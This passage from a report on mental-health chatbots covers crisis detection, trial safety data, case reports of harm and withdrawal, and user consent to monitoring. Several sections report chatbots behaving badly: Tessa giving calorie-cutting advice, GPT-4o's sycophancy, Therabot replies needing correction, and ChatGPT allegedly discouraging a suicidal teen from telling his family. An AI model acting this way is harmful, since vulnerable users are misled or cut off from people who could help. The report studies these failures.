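Only one participant in either phase was an acute case. Their first questionnaire triggered an alert, but they did not respond to clinicians' calls, emails or texts. A month later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The participant again did not answer the phone but replied to a text, and in the exchange that followed disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.

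The participant declined a fuller assessment and a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach their emergency contact. The clinician then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and local police visited. The participant denied any intent to die, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. Nobody can say whether the visit prevented harm. If texting had failed a second time, the study would have reported no acute cases.

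Under this protocol, a case can count as acute only if the person answers a clinician's questions. Glasner and colleagues found one acute case among the 75 people who completed the ASQ, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 7.2%. There is no estimate for the 155 people whom clinicians never reached. They may have been at lower risk and seen no reason to pick up, or at higher risk and hiding it. The pilot's only response was to send them resources and try again to reach them. An operator's rules on pausing or restricting access are the place to decide what it owes such people.

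Many of the unreached people kept talking to the chatbot. In phase 1, 48 of 56 had at least one more conversation with Sona, and 17 were still active a month or more after the alert. In phase 2, 55 of 99 had at least one more. Together these 103 people had 990 further conversations. Sona was therefore still in touch with people who would not answer the phone, although Glasner and colleagues point out that continued use does not mean they were safe. They suggest that future studies try following up within the chat, which could be as simple as asking when a call would suit or whether the person would prefer a text.

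### How well the detector was tested

The researchers ran the conversation detector on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 conversations with ongoing active suicidal ideation, a sensitivity of 100% (the 95% confidence interval starts at 93.8%). It wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 negative conversations, a specificity of 99.4%.

These are strong results on conversations that neither the researchers nor the company had written. But the 309 negatives contained no crisis or weaker warning sign, so the comparison left out the borderline conversations that clinicians disagree about most. Live use will include many of these, so the detector's specificity will probably be lower.

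Clinicians also read the conversations of participants who had triggered an alert, whether through the detector or a questionnaire answer, and found no active ideation that the detector had missed. They did not read the conversations of the 478 phase 2 participants without an alert, so nobody would have noticed if the detector had missed a disclosure in one of them. Glasner and colleagues accept that they could not measure how many disclosures the detector missed.

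### What people said about being contacted

The researchers interviewed seven phase 2 participants about the contact, four whose alert came from the questionnaire and three whose alert came from a conversation. Several said they valued it, even when they did not think they needed help. One said it felt good to have people concerned about them. Another respected the app more after learning that a person was monitoring what they told it.

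Participants were also surprised that a clinician called. Some remembered reading that this might happen but had assumed they would get an automated message, if anything. One was uncomfortable giving an emergency contact's number to someone who had phoned "out of the blue". Participants suggested a separate page at sign-up and an indication of how soon a call might come. An operator that relies on a line in its terms of service should therefore not assume that users have meaningfully agreed to a call.

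Seven interviews can show that some people welcome a call, but not how many do. All seven participants had been in contact with a clinician and agreed to talk for an hour in exchange for a $50 gift card. It would also have been useful to interview anyone who switched off their phone after seeing an unknown number.

### Whether the clinicians' calls helped

In phase 2, 83 of the 133 people with a positive answer at the start completed the questionnaire again after 30 days, and 45 of them (54%) no longer reported suicidal thoughts. This does not show that the calls helped, because suicidal thoughts come and go, more than a third of the group did not return the questionnaire, and there was no comparison group without clinicians. Glasner and colleagues did not set out to test whether the protocol improved anyone's health, and they did not register the study as a clinical trial.

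Most participants whose treatment status the clinicians could establish were already in treatment (18 of 25 in phase 1 and 44 of 62 in phase 2). A call to their own therapist might have helped them more than a call from a stranger. A service whose users lack jobs, insurance or a therapist would probably have higher-risk users and fewer people to refer them to.

The figures may also understate how common suicidal thoughts were. Participants knew before they answered that a positive reply could lead to a phone call, so anyone who dreads such calls had a reason to tick "not at all". The study is also not an independent evaluation. It was written by employees of a company, Digital Therapeutics, and describes the procedures as Sona's own standing protocol.

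### The Therabot trial

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a chatbot improves people's symptoms. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The 210 participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot, which Dartmouth had trained on expert-written therapy dialogues, and put the other 104 on a waiting list as the comparison group. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

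Ninety-five percent of participants tried the chatbot, and those who did averaged 260 messages and about six hours of use. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), average symptoms fell by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder.

Those percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, so they include improvement that would have happened anyway. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, had dropped by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points is a better estimate of Therabot's effect, although people on a waiting list may improve less because they know they are not being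 treated. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results to those of standard outpatient therapy, but no one in the trial was assigned to a therapist.

The trial provides much less evidence about people in crisis. Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists active suicidality under treatment, bipolar disorder and active psychosis as exclusions. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the trial also excluded people with severe depression.

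Staff also watched the conversations closely, although Therabot had its own crisis detector and a button for calling emergency services. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that a study team has to be able to intervene at once, and that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health without supervision. The Dartmouth team has kept to that view. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) described Therabot as still in beta testing, with several more trials finishing or about to start.

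### Larger trials and harder comparisons

A trial almost five times as large compared the chatbot Kai with human care. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. At the end, anxiety scores were 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy, and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list.

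Those two differences are nearly the same, so group therapy apparently helped anxiety no more than waiting did. Kai therefore outperformed a treatment that was not working very well for anxiety. The trial's lead author is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to ConsultantLive (2026).

There were no serious adverse events. Distress rose briefly in 4 of the 336 people who used Kai and 5 of the 331 in group therapy. But according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, the students had only mild to moderate distress, and Kai had a human support team on call day and night. A Reichman University release on EurekAlert! says that signs of acute distress trigger an alert to that team.

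Other 2026 trials found less benefit. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. The trial found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety, though it was too small to rule out a modest effect. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a health chatbot showed no benefit for either condition during pregnancy and after birth. A deployer can't assume that its own chatbot will help just because Therabot did, and a smaller benefit justifies less risk.

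### How trials define and count harm

An adverse event is any harm to a participant during a study, whether or not the product caused it. The definition includes harms from any cause because researchers often can't tell what caused a particular one. If a participant's panic attacks get worse, the cause may be the chatbot or something else, such as losing a job. Researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect by comparing the rates of adverse events in two randomly assigned groups, one with the chatbot and one without.

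*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial of an app from the company Limbic in which participants were asked about any health problem, physical or mental, whether or not it was related to the app. At least one problem was reported by 37.0% of the 322 people with the app and 38.3% of the 209 in the control group. Of the 190 events in the app group, only one included a negative comment about the app, a complaint that it had not relieved stress at work. None met the international standard for a serious adverse event in a medical device trial.

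The rate of adverse events in the Limbic trial was about 30 times the rate of transient distress in the Kai trial, but the Limbic researchers asked about all adverse events, including injuries and infections. The difference therefore does not mean that Limbic's app is more dangerous. Comparing adverse-event rates across trials is of little use unless the researchers used the same definition and looked equally hard for events.

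Papers can report the same trial's results differently. Olisaeloka and colleagues treat Therabot's inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event that required 13 corrections. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a chatbot used alongside group therapy, cites the same trial as having had no adverse events. The second account may be right if only injury to a participant counts, but someone who read only that account would not learn that staff had to intervene 28 times.

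Only two of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed described a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined the term. The two were the Therabot trial and a trial of a generative version of the therapy chatbot Woebot. The Woebot team recorded four undesired events, including a message endorsing being hungover after drinking, but no serious harm. When a paper doesn't mention harm, the study may not have monitored for it.

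Human oversight was also uncommon. Clinicians supervised every reply from Therabot, and trained counsellors did the same for VCounselor. Clinicians also monitored Limbic's chatbot, which was used within group therapy in Britain's National Health Service. A few other teams reviewed flagged messages, controlled the sessions or stayed in contact with participants, but most studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot. The review's search ended in July 2025, so it does not cover the Sona or Kai studies.

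Some newer research has the same gap. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports on chatbots that support cancer patients. Only four assessed safety or adverse events, or planned to, and eight described a way to escalate a crisis. Fifteen mentioned human or expert oversight, which could mean monitoring live conversations or only checking the content in advance.

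Better practice need not be expensive. *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* defined an adverse event as any unintended worsening of a participant's mental state, and named three kinds: stronger psychotic symptoms, suicidal ideation with increased risk, and heightened anxiety and agitation. The study measured symptoms before and after the intervention, and a facilitator sat in on every session and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. By contrast, in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week but did not measure how often the risk detector was wrong. Twice-weekly review can help improve a product, but it is too slow to help someone in immediate danger.

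### Why safety under supervision does not carry over to release

A good safety record in a supervised trial reflects the work of both the chatbot and the staff. Therabot's staff stepped in 28 times, about once for every four participants, though some people may have needed them more than once. Without staff, 13 inappropriate replies would have gone uncorrected. No one can tell from the trial how the other 15 cases would have ended without staff, because the researchers rightly intervened. An estimate of how the chatbot would perform alone should at least count each corrected reply as a failure.

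Trial participants also differ from the users of public apps. Five of the 21 studies in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review excluded anyone with suicidal ideation. In a clinician-supervised pilot with similar exclusions, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert and none needed a phone call. Sona's second phase admitted people with suicidal thoughts and asked every participant about them, and 26.5% triggered an alert. No clinician screens the users of a public app, so they will include the people whom most trials exclude.

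Supervision also gets harder to provide as a service grows. Therabot's staff stepped in 28 times for 106 people over eight weeks. At that rate, with 100,000 users, staff would each week have to step in about 3,300 times and supervise replies to roughly three million messages. At Sona's phase 2 rate, the same number of users would generate about 7,700 alerts a month from conversations alone, or 44,000 including those from the questionnaire. The pilot in *Breaking Barriers*, by contrast, had no alerts, so it provided no evidence about whether the staff's response would have worked.

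Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, has offered its clients an AI coach between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 352,649 conversations with the coach, argues that clinicians can't review every output at that scale. The company instead uses a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which people oversee the system without approving each reply. Olisaeloka and colleagues likewise expect that software will have to choose which conversations people read. Selecting conversations this way is reasonable, but it is a different safeguard from the one in the Therabot trial, and it fails whenever the software overlooks something. A deployer that switches to it needs to test the new arrangement before relying on the trial's results.

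Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. None of the 336 people who used Kai had a serious adverse event, but with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. At that rate, 9,000 of every million similar users would have a serious event within 12 weeks. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 users without a serious event, and a reliable way to find out if one had occurred.

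## Case reports of harm, withdrawal and restriction

Trials are too small to detect rare harms, so people learn about serious failures mostly from individual cases made public through complaints, news reports or lawsuits. Some of these cases led an operator to withdraw or restrict its chatbot. The table compares four such decisions.

| Service | What prompted the decision | Who decided | What they did | What followed |
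|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, for preventing eating disorders | Screenshots of weight-loss advice | The charity that offered it | Took it offline within a day, in May 2023 | The charity and its contractor disagreed about who had approved the change behind the advice |
| Character.AI, for under-18s | Pressure from regulators, safety experts and parents | The company | Ended open-ended chat by 25 November 2025, after a month of time limits | The company was bankrupt by October 2026 |
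| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT | The arrival of newer models | OpenAI | Removed it in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it in February 2026 | Users protested both times |
| Yara, a therapy chatbot | The makers' doubts about users in crisis | The makers | Closed it in November 2025 | A co-founder moved on to work on AI safety |

### How Tessa came to give diet advice

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) funded researchers to build a chatbot called Tessa. They wrote all its replies in advance because they thought AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa's programme of eight ten-minute conversations reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body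 Image and Mental Health*.

Thorbecke reported in *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline* that NEDA quietly launched Tessa in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a generative AI feature that composed new answers. The public was then using a different system from the one the researchers had tested, under the same name.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa suggested healthy eating habits and, when she asked for details, told her how to lose weight by limiting calories. NEDA disabled Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization her screenshots.

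That was quick, but NEDA had received a warning seven months earlier. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity sent it screenshots in which Tessa told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. The wording soon disappeared. Cass said it came from the prewritten script, while the researchers denied having written it. Cass said NEDA also reported a second incident, in early 2023, which involved the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident Cass meant. The text was apparently corrected after each complaint, but someone should also have asked where it had come from.

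Thompson first blamed "bad actors" who had tried to trick the chatbot. She also said that 5,289 people had used Tessa and that NEDA "hadn't seen anything like that", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Maxwell had asked an ordinary question, although other users may well have tried to trick Tessa. The number of users is also weak evidence of safety unless someone was reading their conversations.

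NEDA and Cass never agreed on who had authorised the generative feature. Cass said NEDA's contract covered it, but Thompson told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". On either account, NEDA did not know what it was offering, because it had misunderstood its own contract or because a contractor had changed its health service without it noticing.

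Going back to prewritten replies would not have solved every problem. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever fully rule-based, and describes a user who wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" A clinician could approve that sentence on its own, but the software used it to answer the wrong message.

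NEDA withdrew Tessa just as it was closing its human helpline. KFF Health News reported that the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts and that some people waited six to 11 days for a reply. In March 2023 Thompson had told volunteers that NEDA would move towards Tessa, though she later said this was separate from the decision to close the helpline. Without the helpline or Tessa, people seeking help were left with a screening questionnaire, a map of resources and other services that NEDA was still developing.

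### Character.AI's restriction by age

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. In October 2024 a mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

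In October 2025, while the case was still open, Character.AI announced that it would stop offering open-ended chat to under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported that the company started with a limit of two hours a day and reduced it over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the restriction took effect on 25 November.

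By restricting everyone under 18, Character.AI avoided having to identify which teenagers were in danger, something that automated detectors do badly. But teenagers who were coming to no harm also lost the service. The restriction also depends on knowing users' ages, and the company introduced a new age-checking system at the same time. The restriction does not protect a 15-year-old whom that system classifies as an adult. Whether the change made teenagers safer depends partly on where they went next, since some may have moved to companion apps with fewer safeguards.

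*We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was bankrupt by October 2026. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* says that a would-be buyer has bid $10 million for assets including the app and the record of what users wrote to it, on condition that the company can hand over that record without asking users again. If so, what a teenager confided to the chatbot could pass to a company they have never heard of. Deployers therefore have to plan for what happens to both users and their conversations when a service ends.

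### GPT-4o, Yara and Woebot

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, and many users valued its warmth. It could also be sycophantic, and in April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update within days because it had made this tendency worse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

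OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had taken on the qualities people liked. That 0.1% is probably still hundreds of thousands of people, and they were likely the users most attached to the model. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, although several families were suing over conversations with GPT-4o. The case therefore shows how users react to losing a model, but it is poor evidence about when a company will withdraw one for safety.

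The makers of Yara, a therapy chatbot, gave safety as their reason for withdrawing it. Joe Braidwood, a co-founder, said that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis or with deep trauma turned to it. Yara had only a few thousand users and was short of money, which must have made the decision easier. But Braidwood's reasoning applies to larger services, which people in crisis use too.

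Woebot, a chatbot that used mostly prewritten replies and had been tested in several trials, closed its app in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had no clear route for the language models the company wanted to use. General-purpose chatbots did not need this authorisation because their makers did not market them as treatment. A service can therefore close while less carefully tested ones stay open, so a closure alone is weak evidence of how safe the product was.

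### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They say that he first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about suicide, and that it discouraged him from telling his family.

The family's most important claim for crisis detection is that OpenAI's software detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The complaint alleges that this was because OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety, Fortune (2025) reported. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold while ChatGPT continued the conversations, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so these figures are part of one side's case.

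OpenAI replied in November 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, which need more context, and that its response includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. In its court filing, OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only some sealed.

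The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. ChatGPT may have told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and also continued conversations that a clinician would have handled very differently. Tests with simulated users found a similar gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. The response to each flag matters more than the number of flags. If the flags were only logged, better detection would have made no difference. A single flag is weak evidence that someone is in danger. A tenfold rise in flags on one account over several months is much stronger evidence, but a system that assesses each message separately can't use it.

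No court has yet decided which account is right. In February 2026 a California judge combined 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until another judge could take over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Raines had opposed this. In one week in October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed new complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December 2026 that families were still arguing in a San Francisco court over whether the company can be held legally responsible.

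### What Sophie Rottenberg's chats show

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a log on her laptop of nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the whole log, shared by Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Her parents decided not to sue, so a court is unlikely to examine what happened.

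ChatGPT did suggest the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether Rottenberg contacted it. Her conversations might well have passed the Ash audit, which checked only whether users got crisis resources. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care. ChatGPT had no way to make that connection. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs, including indirect ones that emerge over time, and to direct people to crisis lines and to people they trust. That statement describes the product in 2026 and doesn't explain what happened in Rottenberg's conversations.

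Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. Rottenberg had not told her parents, her best friend or her human therapist that she was suicidal. Being able to tell ChatGPT may have made it easier to hide this from them. But many people conceal suicidal thoughts from everyone, and she might have done the same without ChatGPT. The log of her chats doesn't show what she would otherwise have told her therapist.

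### Harm from taking a chatbot away

In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role play, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users said their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide prevention resources. The company restored the feature for existing users the following month.

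In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to express loss and to mourn it. The chatbot had kept its name, appearance and memories after the update, so a deployer can cause this reaction by updating a chatbot as well as by closing it.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion in another app. Closing one service may therefore move its most attached users to another that has no information about them. Huiqian Lai studied the protests over GPT-4o using 1,482 social media posts. Some users had built their work around the model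 and others had bonded with it. Taking away their choice of model turned individual complaints into a campaign.

This is good evidence that losing a chatbot can cause grief, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm. People who post about a loss or volunteer for an interview are probably among the most upset, and the studies did not track rates of self-harm or hospital treatment. The studies also do not show that the services should have stayed open, because grief after a withdrawal has to be weighed against the harm the chatbot would have done by continuing, which may fall on different people. Operators can, however, control how they withdraw a chatbot. Character.AI gave teenagers almost a month's notice and gradually reduced their chat time, while GPT-4o's users lost it overnight in August 2025. No study has compared the two approaches, but gradual withdrawal gives people time to find other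 support.

### What single cases can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. Maxwell's screenshots showed that Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, could give advice that encourages them. Cases also show how a failure develops. Tessa's failure involved an unnoticed software change, several complaints and a helpline about to close, and a test of the chatbot's replies would not have revealed any of these.

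Case reports can't show how often a failure happens. ICT&health's *Generative AI and mental health* (2026) describes an analysis of 71 news articles that covered only 36 cases, so counting articles would have roughly doubled the total. Journalists hear about deaths when families find the chats and decide to speak, as Rottenberg's did, but crises that a chatbot helped someone through rarely make the news. Researchers who searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients found cases in which chatbot use appeared to have worsened symptoms, mainly delusions, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). But health records also miss cases, because they include chatbot use only if the patient mentioned it or a clinician asked, and the clinician then wrote it down.

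A death after long conversations with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. According to the World Health Organization, about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If a billion people used ChatGPT, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year at that rate, even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, there would be about 900 more or fewer deaths a year, a change far too small to see in news reports. The content of a conversation is better evidence than its timing. A log in which a chatbot discourages someone from telling their family makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed to the death, though it still can't show what the person would have done otherwise.

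Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026). They concluded that it is unclear how often most of the proposed harms occur, and that nobody has studied the causal link between a chatbot's bad replies and users' mental health. Of the 29 empirical papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented prompts and only two studied patients' conversations with a chatbot. The one survey of users in this group suggested that harmful replies are uncommon for regular users, but that is weak evidence about people in crisis. Six of the seven papers on delusions and psychosis were conceptual, with no new data.

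Some of the best evidence on cause comes from a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Distress may therefore explain much of the heavy use seen in the worst cases. That would not excuse a bad reply, because people who are already unwell when they open the chat are the most likely to be hurt by it.

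The review excluded papers about benefits, so it can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. It also included work that had not been peer reviewed and did not grade the quality of individual studies. Its raters agreed only moderately on which papers to include (a kappa of 0.44).

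## Consent to monitoring, human review and outside contact

To connect someone in crisis with another person, a chatbot must reveal at least part of what the user told it. Some users want that, but others confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out. Deployers therefore have to establish what each user agrees to and decide in advance what to do when someone in danger refuses.

### Six kinds of consent

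People who sign up for a chatbot usually accept its terms of service with one click, which may stand for as many as six separate agreements:

| What the user accepts | Who may learn what they wrote | What refusing would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI | Nobody, although the company may store it | They have to find help elsewhere |
| Automated scanning for signs of a crisis | Nobody, unless the software raises an alert | They may get no crisis resources when they need them |
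| People reading their messages | The operator's staff or contractors | Software alone decides how to respond |
| Contact with a relative, clinician or emergency service | The person contacted, who may learn only that there is a concern | Nobody outside can check on them |
| Reuse of conversations to train AI | The developers, and perhaps later owners of the data | Nothing |
| Taking part in research | The researchers | Nothing, unless the service exists only as a study |

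One click can't give consent to all six, because a sensible person might accept some and refuse others. A woman might welcome a helpline number and let a trained reviewer read her messages, but refuse any contact with a husband she is afraid of. If she can only accept everything or leave, the operator can't tell from her click which of these she wanted.

Some of these agreements are also harder for a user to undo than others, and operators should ask more clearly for consent to those. An operator can stop scanning a user's messages at any time, but it can't take back an alert that a relative has already read. Conversations can also outlast the company that collected them, as the bid for Character.AI's chat records shows.

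Many people also fail to take in what they have agreed to. Some Sona participants had read that a clinician might call and were still surprised when one did. In a small survey published by Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, respondents often misunderstood phrases that crisis hotlines use, such as "confidential and anonymous" and "only in extreme circumstances".

Some items in the table can be mandatory. An operator can reasonably make scanning a condition of use, since it can't respond to crises it doesn't detect, but it should then tell users that scanning is required rather than present it as a choice. Requiring users to let their data be used for training or research is much harder to justify, because refusing doesn't make them any less safe.

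### What people in crisis want from a chatbot

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 US adults to write about one time they had turned to a conversational AI in a mental health crisis. They recruited these participants through the website and newsletter of the non-profit Mental Health America. They also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. The researchers defined a crisis broadly, as an overwhelming emotional state, and only four of the 53 participants described active suicidal ideation at the time.

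A third of the respondents had turned to AI because they feared being judged, 32% because they could not reach a professional or friend, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. They used the chatbot mainly to vent (44%), while 19% asked for advice and 11% for information about symptoms. Afterwards, 60% took a step that clinicians recommend in a crisis, such as using a coping skill (22%), seeking professional care (20%) or talking to a friend or relative (18%). None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting one. One person found these suggestions frustrating and went to sleep.

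The respondents chose to fill in a 45-minute survey, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, so the study probably missed many of the worst experiences. It also can't show that the chatbot caused anyone to seek care. But one respondent's account shows why contacting someone's family can go wrong. This person was not out as LGBTQ+ and described living in a homophobic area with a judgemental social circle. An alert to the family might have led to questions that the respondent could not safely answer.

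*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Participants ranked six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular was to acknowledge what the user had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last, so no single default would suit everyone.

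The researchers also calculated a score, from −3 to +3, for how strongly each participant preferred crisis resources or a human to further conversation with the AI. The average was +1.30 for people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 for those with some, and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk. The people most likely to need escalation were, on average, nearly indifferent to it, though not opposed. A deployer that consults only users at low risk will overestimate how welcome its crisis response will be.

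Fear may be part of the reason, as 21.3% of participants had used AI because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have nobody to look after him if the participant went into hospital. Connecting this person to a counsellor would not solve that problem, but asking what made it hard to talk to someone might be a start. However, these are answers to a hypothetical question, and people may want something different in an actual crisis.

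Participants rated honesty about the limits of privacy as more important than emotional warmth. Even a chatbot that sounds kind misleads users about those limits if it promises confidentiality when staff may read the conversation.

Young people in *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly wanted to keep their raw messages private but also wanted chatbots to respond properly to risk. The paper suggests that a chatbot could flag a concern to clinicians without passing on the messages. That works well for telling a relative that something is wrong, but less well for human review, because a reviewer who can't read the messages will struggle to recognise a false alarm.

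Professional opinion favours human oversight, but not necessarily of every message. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* cites 2025 guidance from the American Psychological Association that emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. It warns that reviewers who have to read everything will tire and overlook serious failures. Reviewing only flagged conversations also means that staff see fewer private ones. Users still need to know that someone may read what they wrote if it is flagged.

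### Asking before a crisis, and again during it

Consent is valid only if the person can make the decision. Clinicians call this decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it up, and communicate a choice. Capacity applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to decide whether to ring a friend but be too overwhelmed to decide whether to refuse an ambulance. Suicidal thoughts do not automatically remove capacity, so an operator can't treat everyone who mentions suicide as unable to decide.

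A crisis is a bad time to read a consent form. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* describes suicidal crises as fluctuating and acutely intense only for limited periods. It also cites research suggesting that such crises make it harder for people to identify and describe their emotions.

Psychiatry uses advance directives, in which people write down while they are well how they want to be treated if they become ill. A chatbot could likewise ask new users whom it should contact in a crisis and whom it should never contact.

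The operator should still ask again before it escalates, because the sister a user named last year may have moved abroad or stopped speaking to them. Asking also gives the user a chance to make the call themselves, which is usually better than having a company do it.

Users also need to be able to withdraw consent, or many will never sign up. But if a user tells a chatbot about a suicide plan and removes their emergency contact ten minutes later, the operator can't tell whether this is a considered decision or part of the crisis. If the operator contacts that person anyway, users will learn that withdrawing consent has no effect, but if it doesn't, the advance consent fails when it is most needed. One possible solution is to let users choose beforehand whether a withdrawal takes effect immediately or after a day.

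### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI launched an advance-consent system for adults on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the process has five steps:

1. **Nomination.** The user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings and provides an email address, and preferably a phone number too.
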